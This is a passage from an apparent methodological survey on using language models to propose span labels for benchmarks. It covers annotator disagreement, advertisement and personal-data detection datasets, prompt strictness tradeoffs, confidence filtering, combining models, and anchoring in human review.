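All these scores are calculated as if a person's labels were the truth. *Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, 2025) shows how weak that assumption can be. The study used short selling points that a model had written from hotel descriptions for the travel site trivago. Two crowdworkers checked each of 496 selling points and marked anything incorrect, misleading or impossible to verify from the description.

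The two sets of human labels overlapped little. For hotels with longer descriptions, F1 was 0.20 when the category had to match and 0.34 when it did not. For shorter descriptions, it was 0.11 and 0.28. With one person's labels for the longer descriptions as the gold standard, the other person's precision was 18% and GPT-4o's was 7%. GPT-4o's precision is less bad than it looks, because the second person's was also low.

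GPT-4o marked far too much, often with nonsensical reasons, while o3-mini marked very little but was usually right. Only 24% of the crowdworkers passed the attention checks. In-house experts examined 60 of the spans the workers had marked and found no error in slightly more than half. The researchers suspect that workers who couldn't quickly find a fact in a long description marked it as unsupported.

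An expert can settle this kind of disagreement by finding the fact in the description. Other disagreements come from a gap in the guidelines, such as whether "Dr" is part of a name, and either answer is fine if everyone follows it. A claim that one reader finds misleading and another finds fair may have no single right answer. Scoring a model against one person's choice partly measures whether the model's labels match that person's taste. In such cases, a benchmark builder can keep both labels or leave the case out of the score.

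Huang and Lane (2026), in *SHAM-Bench*, tried to estimate how many apparent model errors are really errors in the human labels. They combined six datasets in which people had marked unsupported claims in machine-written text. GPT-5-mini's spans overlapped 7,542 of the 10,066 human spans (74.9%), but the boundaries were often far apart. Model spans that were too long had an average of 23 extra words, and those that were too short missed an average of 31.

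Another model, GPT-5.4, then classified the 2,524 human spans that GPT-5-mini had missed completely, and attributed 64% of them to human labelling errors. If that is right, and all the overlapped spans are genuine, GPT-5-mini found about 89% of the true spans instead of 75%. But nobody checked GPT-5.4's classifications by hand, and two OpenAI models may well overlook the same unsupported claims. The true figure could lie anywhere between 75% and 89%.

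### Precision and recall on names, medical notes and personal data

Names and identity numbers are less open to interpretation, and models score much higher on them. Merdjanovska and colleagues report F1 and the mix of errors, which are enough to estimate precision and recall under exact matching. The table shows results for their best set of model labels for each dataset, all from GPT-OSS-120B, alongside results from two studies of personal data.

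| Task | Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names in news, 4 categories | GPT-OSS-120B | about 86% | about 84% |
| Names in mixed texts, 18 categories | GPT-OSS-120B | about 71% | about 71% |
| Names in Wikipedia | GPT-OSS-120B | about 79% | about 80% |
| Chemicals and diseases | GPT-OSS-120B | about 82% | about 68% |
| Personal data in maths tutoring chats | Claude 4.5 Opus | 90.5% | 72.0% |
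| Personal data in maths tutoring chats | Claude 4.5 Haiku | 83.1% | 62.0% |
| Identifying details in nursing notes | Gemma 4 26B, with fixed rules | 83.2% | 96.5% |

The texts and matching rules differ between rows, so the rows are not a ranking of models. Burkin, for example, counted any overlap as a match in the nursing notes. Stronger models have appeared since these tests and may do better.

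*Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) reports that Presidio, a widely used detection tool from Microsoft, had a precision of only 25.4% on maths tutoring chats, which are full of numbers that look like identifiers. Claude Opus avoided nearly all of Presidio's false positives but missed more than a quarter of the personal data. A person reviewing its labels would mostly see correct ones and could easily conclude that it had found everything.

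An average can also hide which items a model misses. In *REDACT*, Vats, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) tested models on 1,000 artificial records in 25 languages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached an F1 of 0.64 and GPT-4.1 reached 0.60, when any overlapping span with the right category counted as correct. On the most sensitive details, such as health, religion and criminal records, their recall was 0.77 and 0.74. The two models found 84% and 78% of partial mentions such as "J. Smith", but fewer of the details that someone had already masked, such as "[NAME]". Whether a mask counts as personal data depends on the guidelines, so some of those misses may reflect a different reading of the task.

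Burkin's system balances precision and recall better. Its model runs on a single computer inside the hospital, so no notes leave the site. During development, the model alone found 95.6% of the identifying details, with 87.6% precision. Adding a detector trained on clinical notes raised recall to 98.7% but cut precision to 57.1%. That may be a good trade for removing patients' names, but a benchmark builder would have to pay people to delete the extra labels.

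Burkin also had the model check the labels. When it reviewed only the clinical detector's spans, and was not allowed to reject places or organisations, precision rose by 11.9 points and the model rejected two true spans out of 844. When it also reviewed its own spans, precision rose by only 3.3 points and recall fell from 95.7% to 71.1%. The model rejected about a quarter of the true identifiers, most of which it had found itself.

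## How are advertising passages labelled in chatbot answers, videos and podcasts?

Advertising passages are harder to label than names or identity numbers. Their boundaries are unclear, and a passage is often an advertisement because someone paid for it, which the words may not show. Some benchmark builders avoid the problem by having a model insert advertisements into existing texts, so they know which passages are advertisements. Others use a model or people to find advertisements already in the text, audio or video.

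### Advertisements planted by a model

*Webis Generated Native Ads 2025* (Heineking, Zelch and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset for training ad blockers for chatbots. It was first used in Touché, a yearly competition for systems that analyse arguments, and *Overview of Touché 2025* (Kiesel, Çöltekin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team built it. They prepared 9,062 queries, mostly about things people buy, and collected answers from four AI search services (Brave, Microsoft Copilot, Perplexity and You.com). They also gathered 11,613 real products and services from the sponsored results of an ordinary search engine. They then told language models such as GPT-4o to work an advertisement for one of these into an answer.

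*Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles* (Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the dataset in which 13,996 of the 44,727 answers contain an inserted advertisement. Because the advertisements were inserted, nobody had to search for them and risk overlooking some. If a benchmark's builder had inserted the 1,000 true spans in the running example, we would know exactly how many a model had missed.

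The dataset also gives the position of each advertisement, but the positions are less certain. The team doesn't explain how it worked them out, on the dataset's record page or in the two papers, and doesn't report that anyone checked them. The obvious method, comparing each answer before and after the insertion and marking whatever is new, works only if the model copied the rest of the answer exactly, which models often fail to do.

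The model may also have inserted the advertisement incorrectly. The 2025 competition asked teams to build systems that write advertisements into answers, and Kiesel and colleagues read up to 100 answers from each entry. In 20 answers, all for products as vague as "health insurance plan", the system had attached the product's selling points to something else. Nine others contained the model's working notes. These answers came from the competitors' models, so the error rate in the dataset may differ, but reading a few hundred of the dataset's answers in the same way would have taken little work.

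### Promotion in answers without a planted advertisement

In the dataset for Touché's *Advertisement in Retrieval-Augmented Generation 2026*, a "no advertisement" label means only that the team didn't insert one. In the example on the task page, a user asks for a cheap cold brew coffee maker, and the search service recommends three, calling one of them "durable and efficient". A model then added three sentences about a tea company's bottle. Only those three sentences are labelled as advertising, not the praise for the coffee maker.

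Answers labelled as free of advertising can still contain promotional language, especially in response to commercial queries. It is impossible to tell from the data whether any of it was paid for. The narrow definition is reasonable because an ad blocker should probably leave honest recommendations alone. But if a detector marks the praise for the coffee makers as advertising, that counts as a false positive, even if many readers would also call it advertising.

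Kiesel and colleagues examined their detector's false alarms in the competition entries. Thirteen of the answers used the verb "consider" and eight had very positive wording. Another 26 had bold text or headlines, and flagging those was clearly a mistake. The eight very positive answers are less clear, and nobody asked independent readers whether they sounded like advertising. Readers might not have settled it, since earlier research that Kiesel and colleagues cite found that people also struggle to spot advertisements in generated answers.

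### Finding the answer and finding the words

Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues trained several detectors on the dataset. The best one, based on a small model called ModernBERT, labels every token (a word or piece of a word). It reached an F1 of 0.997 at identifying answers that contained an advertisement, missing three of 1,904.

Part of that score comes from the similarity between the training and test data, because the same models wrote the advertisements in both, following the same prompts. In the 2025 competition, the teams had only an older dataset to train on, and the best F1 was 0.77. A smaller model, MiniLM, scored 0.58 after training on the older data and 0.957 after training on the new. The test sets differed slightly, with 6,748 answers for the first score and 6,220 for the second, but too little to explain the gap.

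Heineking and colleagues then had models rewrite the test advertisements in new styles. An overt advertisement praises the product openly, while a covert one might mention it as one option among several. MiniLM's recall fell from 0.938 to 0.627 on covert advertisements that newer models wrote using rational reasons. ModernBERT's recall never fell below 0.988, so it had learned more than patterns specific to the original models. The researchers note as a limitation that every advertisement was added to a finished answer. Some proposed advertising systems would instead let advertisers influence the choice of each word as the chatbot writes. The whole answer could then favour a product without containing any passage to label.

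ModernBERT did much worse at marking the exact words. The dataset divides each advertisement into the product, the advertiser and the remaining advertising text. Under exact matching, ModernBERT identified these parts with a precision of 0.778, a recall of 0.818 and an F1 of 0.798.

The strict matching rule could account for most of the drop from 0.997 or for none of it. For every 1,000 true entities (products, advertisers and stretches of advertising text), these figures imply about 1,051 labels, of which 818 were right and 233 wrong, with 182 entities missed. Suppose the detector had found all 182 but got their boundaries slightly wrong. Counting any overlap as correct would then give 1,000 right labels out of 1,051:

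- Precision = 1,000 / 1,051 = 95.1%
- Recall = 1,000 / 1,000 = 100%
- F1 = 97.5%

In that case the strict rule would explain about nine-tenths of the drop, but it would explain none of it if no wrong label overlapped a missed entity. Heineking and colleagues don't report how many wrong labels did. Boundary errors probably played a large part, since the detector flagged almost every answer with an advertisement and the remaining advertising text has no natural start or end. But a detector that marked the product and missed the advertiser would also have flagged the answer.

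The 2026 competition included a task on marking the advertising passages. Touché scores the marked passages by overlap, which suits the data better than exact matching. In the coffee example, the dataset records the advertisement as three spans, one for each sentence. Under exact matching, a system that marked the whole passage as a single span would get three misses and a false positive, even though its answer was nearly perfect. However, the task uses only answers that contain an advertisement, so it doesn't penalize systems that tend to mark passages in answers without one.

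### Segments found by a model

Videos with real sponsorships come with no record of which passages were inserted as advertising. In *Leveraging ChatGPT for Sponsored Ad Detection and Keyword Extraction in YouTube Videos*, Kok-Shun and Chan (2025) gave 421 transcripts from six educational channels to GPT-4o. The prompt began "Find the ad", specified the output format and told the model to return nothing if there was no advertisement. It did not define an advertisement, so GPT-4o's output determined whether a plug for the presenter's own course counted.

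The researchers had no reference labels. They checked a small sample of videos by hand but do not report the results, and they state that people have not verified the labels. They planned to label a sample later and calculate precision, recall and F1. Their finding that about half of the videos contain sponsored segments is therefore based on GPT-4o's unverified labels.

In their data, GPT-4o found advertisements in 45% of the automatically generated transcripts and 57% of the manually written ones. The rate was higher for manual transcripts on all five channels that had both kinds. On SciShow, a science channel, it found advertisements in 23 of 28 manual transcripts and 23 of 47 automatic ones. The kind of transcript doesn't affect whether a video has a sponsor, so GPT-4o may have missed advertisements in the rougher automatic text. Alternatively, the two sets may contain different videos,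 and channels may take more care over captions for sponsored ones. Running GPT-4o on both kinds of transcript for the same videos would have distinguished between these explanations without any human labels.

### Segments marked by people

Listening to whole podcasts is slow, so Reddy, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Extraneous Content in Podcasts*, used listener behaviour to choose which parts annotators would read. The researchers, most of them at Spotify, plotted how many listeners remained at each second of an episode. Dips in the curve suggested that people were skipping something. Annotators read the transcript from 60 seconds before each dip to 90 seconds after it and marked anything unrelated to the episode.

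The annotators found no such content in 38.4% of the dips in listening. Many of those dips were introductions, or advertisements that software had added to the audio later and that were therefore missing from the transcript. Missed advertisements are harder to detect, because an advertisement that listeners sat through left no dip, and no annotator read that part of the episode. The gold labels therefore cover only the stretches that people skipped, which probably contain the more obvious advertisements.

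A model trained on these labels reached an F1 of 0.769 on transcript sentences, with a precision of 0.690 and a recall of 0.870. Reddy and colleagues used it to label another 6,401 dips as a silver set. Training on those raised a final model's accuracy on test sentences from 88.7% to 96.6%, which suggests that silver labels can be useful for training even when they are too inaccurate to test against.

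For the master's thesis *Identifying Advertisements in Podcasts*, Wolf (2025) labelled 160 episodes by hand. He looked for unusual stretches in the waveform, then skipped through the episode to confirm them and find others. Advertisements recorded by the advertiser often stand out in the waveform, but those read by the host are likely to blend in. Podcast companies also insert advertisements when an episode is downloaded, depending on the date and the listener's location, so the start and end times labelled in one copy may not match another.

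Wolf describes a system by Dahlin, another student, that downloads an episode from two locations and treats whatever differs as advertising. The method labels real advertisements with almost no human work, but it misses any that are the same in both copies, including those the host reads out during the recording.

For videos, the largest source of human labels is SponsorBlock, a browser extension that skips sponsored segments on YouTube. Viewers mark where a segment starts and ends, and others can vote on the mark. Wolf trained a model on 1,000 long videos with these marks, but it didn't work well on podcasts. He blames, among other things, "subpar" annotation quality and the lack of advertiser-produced ads, which YouTube doesn't let creators build into their videos. His experiment can't show how much each factor contributed.

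SponsorBlock's votes probably catch false positives better than missed segments. Viewers have a reason to vote against a mark that skips real content, but when an advertisement is unmarked there is nothing to vote on, and they have to submit a new segment.

SponsorBlock also supplied the segments for ChildSafeAds, a 2026 competition on advertising in videos likely to reach children and teenagers. The *Call For Interest*, posted by the Association for Computational Linguistics, promised "community-verified sponsored segments" and a test of how well systems detect commercial content. *ChildSafeAds Shared Task 2026* (Bertaglia, Goanta and colleagues, 2026) reports that a segment needed at least one more vote for it than against it, so a single viewer's approval could be enough. The finished benchmark can't test detection, as the organisers acknowledge, because all 3,360 videos contain a marked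 segment and there are no examples of ordinary content.

People supplied only the segments. GPT-5.4 assigned the labels that systems have to predict: the type of offer, the product category and possible legal problems, such as an unclear disclosure. The organisers, including a legal expert, read samples and revised the prompts, but they did not have two people label the same items. They had a second model, GPT-5.6-luna, label 504 of the segments.

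| Label | Segments with identical labels from both models |
|---|---|
| Type of offer | 94.4% |
| Product categories | 66.3% |
| Possible legal problems | 44.4% |

The models differed in a consistent direction on the legal labels. GPT-5.4 labelled 98 segments as having an inadequate disclosure where GPT-5.6-luna did not, and GPT-5.6-luna labelled 128 segments as having a misleading claim where GPT-5.4 did not. Without using a second annotator, one competing team found another sign that the labels were unstable. Nearly identical segments in the training data received the same set of legal labels only 43–63% of the time. Neither check shows which labels are right. Bertaglia and colleagues therefore warn against reading much into small differences on the leaderboard, where 0.033 separates the top four entries.

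### Endorsements, self-promotion and endings

A host who says that she loves her new mattress may have a contract with the manufacturer or may simply like it. Her words can be the same in both cases, so careful reading doesn't always show whether the passage is an advertisement. *Nürnberg NLP at ChildSafeAds 2026* (2026), a paper by one of the competing teams, cites earlier work in which models did markedly worse on ambiguous social media posts and most often misread the cues in hidden advertising.

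The platform's own records are also unreliable. YouTube's "Includes paid promotion" notice was absent from 45.5% of the ChildSafeAds videos, although viewers had marked a sponsorship in every one. Some of those marks may be wrong, but a benchmark that relied on the notice would probably count many real sponsorships as ordinary content. If a passage has neither a disclosure nor a record of payment, a benchmark builder can label it "promotional" instead of "paid", or exclude it from scoring.

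Self-promotion needs a rule, and the rules differ. The datasets also set the edges of a passage in different ways.

| Source | Self-promotion | Edges of the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Touché | Counts only if planted | Character positions, also extended to full sentences |
| Kok-Shun and Chan | Left to GPT-4o | Start time and duration |
| Reddy and colleagues | Counts | Chosen by annotators, preferably at sentence breaks |
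| Bertaglia and colleagues | Not included; SponsorBlock has a separate category | Start and end times set by viewers |

If a host promotes her own book, a system trained on the podcast labels would mark the passage as advertising. A benchmark built from SponsorBlock's sponsorship category would count that as a false positive, even though the mark is correct under the podcast guidelines. Scores for "advertisement detection" on the two kinds of data are therefore not comparable unless someone first removes or relabels the self-promotion.

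The end of an advertising passage is harder to locate than the start. In one of Reddy and colleagues' examples, a promotion for a podcast about dogs leads into the words "And now back to the story". Those words don't advertise anything, but they are there only because of the promotion. In the same study, boundaries set automatically from dips in listening differed from the annotators' by an average of 16.0 words at the start and 35.2 at the end. A system that started 16 words late and stopped 35 words early on a 150-word advertisement would mark 99 of its words. It would score zero under exact matching, but scoring by shared words would give it a precision of 100%, a recall of 66% and an F1 of 80%.

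When a model has inserted the advertisement, the span is the text the model added. The tea company's advertisement therefore includes its opening question about drinking cold brew on the go, even though that question names no product. For natural texts, annotators could adapt a test from another part of the 2026 competition, in which systems removed the advertisement from an answer and people rated how fluent, relevant and correct the remaining text was. Annotators could delete the marked words and read what is left. The span is too short if a stray "back to the story" remains, and too long if part of the story is missing.

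## Should the model propose too many labels or too few?

If people are going to check the labels, it is usually better for the model to propose too many than too few. When a model marks every passage that might be an advertisement, many of its labels are wrong, but reviewers can delete those when they see them. Marking only the obvious advertisements produces fewer wrong labels but leaves out true spans, which reviewers can find only by reading the text. Proposing too many labels loses its advantage if reviewers let many of the wrong ones through.

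### What wrong and missing labels cost

Suppose in the running example a reviewer needs 10 seconds to judge a proposed span and a minute to read a document closely. Finding the 150 missed spans means reading all 500 documents, which takes 500 minutes, or at least 3 minutes and 20 seconds per span. Now suppose a looser prompt finds 100 of the missed spans and adds 500 wrong ones. The reviewer has 600 more proposals to judge, which takes 100 minutes, or one minute per true span gained.

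Reading takes 500 minutes no matter how few spans are missing. The looser prompt leaves only 50 missing, so finding them by reading would take at least 10 minutes each.

Rejecting a label is this quick only when the mistake is easy to see, as when "May" is labeled a person in "will join in May". *From Unreliable to Usable* (Qian, 2026) describes a harder case, in which two inexpensive models listed the hacker groups, software vulnerabilities and attack techniques in reports on hacking campaigns. Their recall was 81% to 98%, but their precision was 6% to 34%. For vulnerabilities, a reviewer would have had to reject roughly 15 proposals for each one kept.

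The models invented almost none of these. Qian estimates that about two-thirds were names that the report mentioned only as background, so a reviewer would have to follow the whole story to reject them. Another fifth belonged to the campaign but were missing from the gold labels, which list only the main ones. These estimates are based on judgements by two other language models, and no person has checked them.

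### Three prompts compared

The table compares three prompts on the 1,000 true spans. It assumes that reviewers keep every right label and add none.

| Prompt | Right | Wrong | Missed | F1 as proposed | F1 if reviewers reject all wrong labels | F1 if they reject 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 700 | 50 | 300 | 80.0% | 82.4% | 81.6% |
| Standard | 850 | 200 | 150 | 82.9% | 91.9% | 89.0% |
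| Loose | 950 | 700 | 50 | 71.7% | 97.4% | 88.0% |

With perfect reviewers, the loose prompt gives the best final labels, because the only errors left are missed spans and it misses the fewest. A builder who compared only the models' proposals would drop it, because it has the lowest F1 before review. If reviewers reject only 70% of the wrong labels, 210 wrong labels remain from the loose prompt and 60 from the standard one, and the standard prompt gives slightly better final labels.

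The formula for F1 from right and wrong labels gives the point where the two prompts are equal:

F1 after review = 2 × right / (2 × right + missed + wrong × share let through)

The loose prompt is better than the standard prompt only if reviewers catch more than 75.3% of the wrong labels. The strict prompt is never the best choice here, even if reviewers reject nothing. The builder needs to estimate the reviewers' catch rate before choosing a prompt, and that rate may change with the length of the list.

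Prompts with almost equal F1 can still differ in precision and recall. At a 70% rejection rate, the loose prompt ends with 82% precision and 95% recall, and the standard prompt with 93% precision and 85% recall. The loose prompt would suit a benchmark that must contain nearly every true span, while the standard prompt would suit one that must contain few wrong labels.

### Changing the prompt

The simplest way to change how many labels a model proposes is to change its instructions. In Auto-Features, a looser prompt raised recall and lowered precision. *TriggerBench* (2026), which tests whether models remember to intervene at the right moment, found a similar tradeoff. Its researchers warned GPT-5.2, which intervened too often, that false alarms would be heavily penalized, and they pushed the more cautious GPT-4o to intervene more. They concluded that such prompts may trade precision against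 recall without making the model better at the task.

Some models barely respond to instructions about which kind of error is worse. *Using tournaments to calculate AUROC for zero-shot classification with LLMs* (Yoon, Bulovic and Miller, 2025) tested two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.2 3B, on judging whether sentences were grammatical and whether medical studies supported a claim. Telling the models that false positives were worse than missed cases never raised precision by more than a point, and it lowered Llama's precision on the grammar task from 86.8% to 75.9%. Telling them the opposite raised recall on the grammar task, from 87.7% to 92.9% for GPT-4o-mini, but changed nothing on the medical task.

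Models also differ in how many labels they propose by default. In one English test set from *Universal NER v2* (2026), a multilingual collection of texts with names marked, people marked 682 names and GPT-5 Mini marked 1,262. The model had probably also marked general references to organisations, which are not names. A builder using that model may need a stricter prompt just to get a reasonable list, so it makes sense to try several prompts on a small hand-labelled sample first.

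### Cutting the list by confidence

A builder can collect a long list and drop the spans in which the model has least confidence, instead of rewording the prompt. Some models report a probability for each token they write. *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains* (2026) combines these into one score per span with the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of the n probabilities. For a span of three tokens with probabilities 0.99, 0.98 and 0.30, the ordinary average is 0.76 and the geometric mean is 0.66. The one doubtful token, which might be a misspelled drug name, lowers the geometric mean more than the ordinary average.

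When a company doesn't release these probabilities, builders can ask the model how confident it is, or run it several times and count how often each span appears. In Qian's tests of both methods, the models typically stated a confidence of 80% or more when only 5% to 32% of their answers were right. Repetition worked better. The 30% of answers that recurred most often in five runs had precision 12 to 23 points higher than the full list, depending on the model and the type of label.

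The cut-off has to be chosen using labelled data. *On-Device Named-Entity Recognition* (2026) chose cut-offs on one part of its data and applied them to another. Most F1 scores rose by 0.01 to 0.06, though one model with very unreliable confidence scores gained more than 0.13 on two datasets. Qian found that a fixed cut-off did not carry over from older reports to newer ones, although the ranking still helped. A cut-off can only remove spans, so it never raises recall. If reviewers will reject the bad labels anyway, the builder has good reason to set it low.

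### Combining several models

With two or more models, a builder can keep every span that any model proposed (the union) or only the spans that all of them proposed (the intersection). Suppose two models each find 850 of the 1,000 true spans, and their misses are independent. The union then contains about 978 true spans and the intersection about 723. If each model also marks 200 wrong spans, with no overlap, the union has 400 wrong spans and the intersection has none. Kim and colleagues found that real models make many of the same mistakes, so in practice a union recovers fewer missed spans than in this example, and an intersection keeps some wrong ones.

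Combining the findings of several models can still help a lot. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) had five models look for 24 known defects in an existing benchmark. The best single model's findings matched 13 exactly, and the five models' combined findings matched 20.

Keeping only the labels that two methods agree on can look better than it is, because reviewers accept most of those labels even when correct ones have been left out. *ABCD-LINK* (Basch, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2025) had people check proposed links between sentences in two documents, such as a reviewer's comment and the passage of a paper it criticises. One method used a search program that ranks sentences by similarity. The other added a language model that chose from the search results. Annotators accepted 73.1% of the links that both methods proposed, 56.7% of those proposed only by the method with the language model,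 and 30.3% of those proposed only by the search program.

The researchers then labelled every link in about a tenth of the material. The links that both methods proposed covered only 54% of the true links between news articles and 26% of those between reviews and papers. The language-model method alone covered 77% and 59%. The samples were small, with 80 and 102 links. A builder who kept only the links that both methods proposed, which had the highest acceptance rate, would have lost many true ones.

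Majority voting is a compromise between proposing too many labels and too few. *Named Entity Recognition of Historical Texts via Large Language Model* (2025) runs one model three times and gives each word the label that most runs chose, or none if all three differ. Voting removes accidental labels, but it can't recover a span that the model misses every time.

Extra models can also help people look for missing answers. In *LongBench Pro* (2026), a set of questions about long documents, two annotators first checked that each part of an answer was correct. They then looked for missing parts and could consult the answers of five models. However, reviewers may stop looking once they have been through the models' suggestions.

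If a model proposes more labels than people can check, another model can remove some first. *ToMMeR* (2025) gathers as many candidate names as it can, then has GPT-4.1-mini delete those that don't fit a definition. The second model may also delete correct spans, as Burkin's model did when it checked its own labels.

### A recall-first test on a Galician word

Míguez-Rego (2026), in *Large language models as first-pass filters for corpus annotation*, tested the approach on the Galician noun "pobo". The word normally means "people", but some speakers also use it for a town or village, as in Spanish. A linguist studying the second use has to pick it out of thousands of examples.

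Three linguists, including Míguez-Rego, separately labelled 300 examples, which took each of them about an hour and three-quarters. By majority vote, 37 examples meant or could have meant a settlement. Four Claude models then labelled the same examples, with instructions to keep any doubtful case because a person would check it. Each model worked once without sample answers and once after seeing 100 labelled examples. The counts of errors in the study give these results:

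| Model | Kept for review | Wrongly kept | Missed, of 37 | F1 | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 23 | 0 | 14 | 76.7% | 67.3% |
| Opus 4 | 48 | 17 | 6 | 72.9% | 79.1% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 50 | 18 | 5 | 73.6% | 80.8% |
| Opus 4.5 | 65 | 28 | 0 | 72.5% | 86.9% |
| Opus 4.5, after 100 examples | 48 | 11 | 0 | 87.1% | 94.4% |

F2 is a version of F1 that weights each missed case four times as heavily as each false positive. Among the four models tested without sample answers, Sonnet 4 scored highest on F1 despite missing 14 of the 37 cases, while Opus 4.5 scored highest on F2 and missed none. All four had the same instructions to prefer false positives to missed cases, but Sonnet 4 produced no false positives. Adding the 100 examples helped both Opus models but made both Sonnet models slightly worse.

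Míguez-Rego estimates that the best filter would cut the work for the full set of 6,293 examples from 36 hours and 43 minutes to 5 hours and 52 minutes. The estimate assumes that checking a kept example takes as long as labelling a new one.

Thirty-seven cases are too few to support the study's claim that this saving lost no information. A filter that misses 8% of cases would still have about a 5% chance of finding all 37, and it would lose around 60 of the roughly 776 cases expected in the full set. Míguez-Rego also refined the prompt until one model's recall against the linguists' majority labels passed 95%, so the test examples were not entirely new to it. The task was also easier than marking spans because an ordinary word search had already found every "pobo".

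### Sending reviewers to the doubtful labels

When there are too many labels to check, builders can use models to choose which ones people review. The best ones to review first depend on how accurate the labels already are. If most are right, reviewers should start with the ones that look wrong.

*Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) applied this to two benchmarks that pair English sentences with translations into formal logic. GPT-4 wrote the MALLS translations, and the benchmark's builders said people had checked the test items. Two reviewers trained in logic nevertheless found errors in 42 of the 100 MALLS items and 117 of the 275 FOLIO items they examined.

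The researchers then had a model judge each original translation. The model output "yes", "no" or "?", and for "no" and "?" it also generated a replacement, which went into the dataset. People would review unreadable outputs first, then "?", then "no", and "yes" last. The table shows how much of each dataset a person would have to review before 90% of it was correct, with Google's Gemma 4 31B as the model.

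| Starting labels | Order of review | FOLIO | MALLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Random | 76% | 76% |
| New translations by Gemma | Random | 61% | 29% |
| Original, with Gemma's replacements | By Gemma's answers | 20% | 5% |

These figures come from a simulation in which the reviewer corrects every error in the items they review. Part of the gain comes from Gemma's replacements, not the review order. With the best prompt, reviewing 1% of MALLS was enough to reach 90%, so the replacements must have brought it close to that level before the review.

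About half of the items received a "yes", and more than 97% of those were correct. If nobody reviewed that half of FOLIO, up to about four errors would remain in it. Weaker models leave more errors, and averaged over three models and all the prompts, about 90% of the "yes" items in the two benchmarks were correct. Prompts that told Gemma to be suspicious of every translation worked significantly worse than neutral ones, probably because they put more correct items at the front of the queue.

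With a list as noisy as Qian's, reviewers would instead start with the labels most likely to be right. In a simulation, reviewing the 20% of vulnerabilities that recurred most often would have found 96% of the correct ones. Ordering by recurrence failed for hacker groups, where 11 of the first 13 answers were wrong. Qian also added one false sentence to each of 45 reports, linking a made-up vulnerability to the attack. The two models accepted it in 43 and 45 of the reports, usually with high confidence, and kept giving it in repeated runs. Reviewers can therefore use confidence to decide which labels to check first, but they still need to check them.

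Disagreement between two sets of labels is another signal. Musacchio, Giner Pulero and colleagues (2026), in *QuanReview*, present a tool that compares human labels with a model's. They used it on quantities in humanitarian reports, where each record contains a number, its unit, a modifier such as "at least" and the type of event. The human version had 4,457 records in 635 documents, and GPT-4.1 supplied the other version. In 53 documents there were no conflicts, and the tool accepted those automatically. It sorted the records in the rest as follows:

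| Record | Number | What the tool did | Errors that could remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical in both versions | 792 | Kept it | Mistakes that both made |
| Only in the human version | 434 | Kept it | False positives |
| Only in the model's version | 287 | Set it aside for a second round | Missed spans |
| In both, with different details | 3,131 | Sent it to reviewers | Reviewers' own mistakes |

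Eight reviewers settled the 3,131 conflicts. To limit anchoring, the tool hid which version came from the model and showed the two in random order. Reviewers combined details from both versions in 82.7% of the outcomes they decided. They accepted the human version unchanged 522 times and the model's 24 times.

This routing saved less work than Yi's, where two models agreed on more than 85% of fields. Here the conflicts equalled about 70% of the human records. The reviewers also spent their time on records that both versions had found, deciding which details were right. False positives and missed spans were most likely among the 721 records that only one version contained, but no reviewer saw those records in this round. Musacchio and colleagues didn't measure how many of them were errors.

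Reviewers could also flag a pair to send it back for fresh labelling, but they could not flag a quantity missing from both versions. When five reviewers checked the same ten documents, 65 of the 78 pairs received at least one flag, and the reviewers' agreement on which pairs to flag was no better than chance (kappa −0.01). Whether a pair was sent back therefore depended largely on who reviewed it.

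## Do human reviewers correct the model or follow it?

A long list of labels proposed by the model is useful only if reviewers reject most of the wrong ones, and anchoring makes that less likely. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described anchoring in 1974, showing that people's estimates drift towards a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one. A reviewer may keep a wrong label because it is already there, or miss a span that should be labelled because the model left it unmarked.

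Most experiments find that people's labels move towards the suggestions they see. It is much less clear whether that makes the labels worse, because the suggestions are often right.

### Early experiments on grammar

People were correcting machine labels long before language models existed. The Penn Treebank is a large collection of English text with grammatical labels. For this collection, a program tagged each word as a noun, a verb and so on, and people corrected the tags. According to the project's 1993 paper, tagging from scratch took twice as long as correcting, with twice as much disagreement between annotators and about 50% more errors.

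*Influence of Pre-annotation on POS-tagged Corpus Development* (Fort and Sagot, 2010) tests whether the accuracy of machine tags affects the accuracy of the annotators who correct them. Two annotators tagged 50 Treebank sentences by hand. Later they corrected machine tags for the same sentences, half from a tagger with 96.4% accuracy and half from one with 81.6%. The table gives the annotators' accuracy on each half.

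| Annotator | By hand | Correcting the good tagger | By hand | Correcting the poor tagger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | 98.4% | 98.2% | 98.1% | 95.8% |
| Weaker | 94.1% | 97.1% | 94.6% | 95.2% |

Suggestions helped the weaker annotator both times. The stronger one did worse with the poor tagger's suggestions and made mistakes so obvious that Fort and Sagot attributed them to lapses in concentration. Both annotators felt they had concentrated harder without suggestions.

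These figures also allow a rough estimate of how many wrong labels reviewers catch. At their usual error rates, the poor tagger would have given each annotator about 96 wrong tags in 523 words, and 22 to 25 errors remained after correction. The good tagger would have given each about 18 in 512 words, and 9 to 15 remained. The annotators therefore removed about three-quarters of the poor tagger's errors but only a fifth to a half of the good tagger's. The counts are small, but it makes sense that people check less carefully when nearly every tag is right.

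*Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016) measured anchoring more directly. Five trained students worked on 360 sentences by learners of English, marking each word's part of speech, the word it depends on and the relation between the two. For each sentence, one student labelled from scratch, another reviewed that student's labels, and two more each corrected the output of a different parser, a program that analyses grammar. None of these three reviewers knew whether a person or a program had produced the labels.

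The two parsers did almost equally well against labels made only by people, linking and labelling 82.3% and 82.1% of words correctly. They scored 89.2% and 87.9% respectively against labels made by correcting their own output, and each beat the other on the labels derived from its own output. A benchmark made by correcting a system's output can therefore favour that system.

A fifth student then ranked the competing labels for each sentence without knowing their sources. For relations, the students in this role preferred the human-only label to the corrected parser label in about 60% of disagreements. The figure was about 80% when the reviewer had approved a label that only one parser proposed, and 52% when both parsers had proposed the same label. Berzak and colleagues conclude that correcting a parser's output lowers quality. However, two people had worked on each human-only label and only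 one on each corrected label, so some of the difference may come from the extra person.

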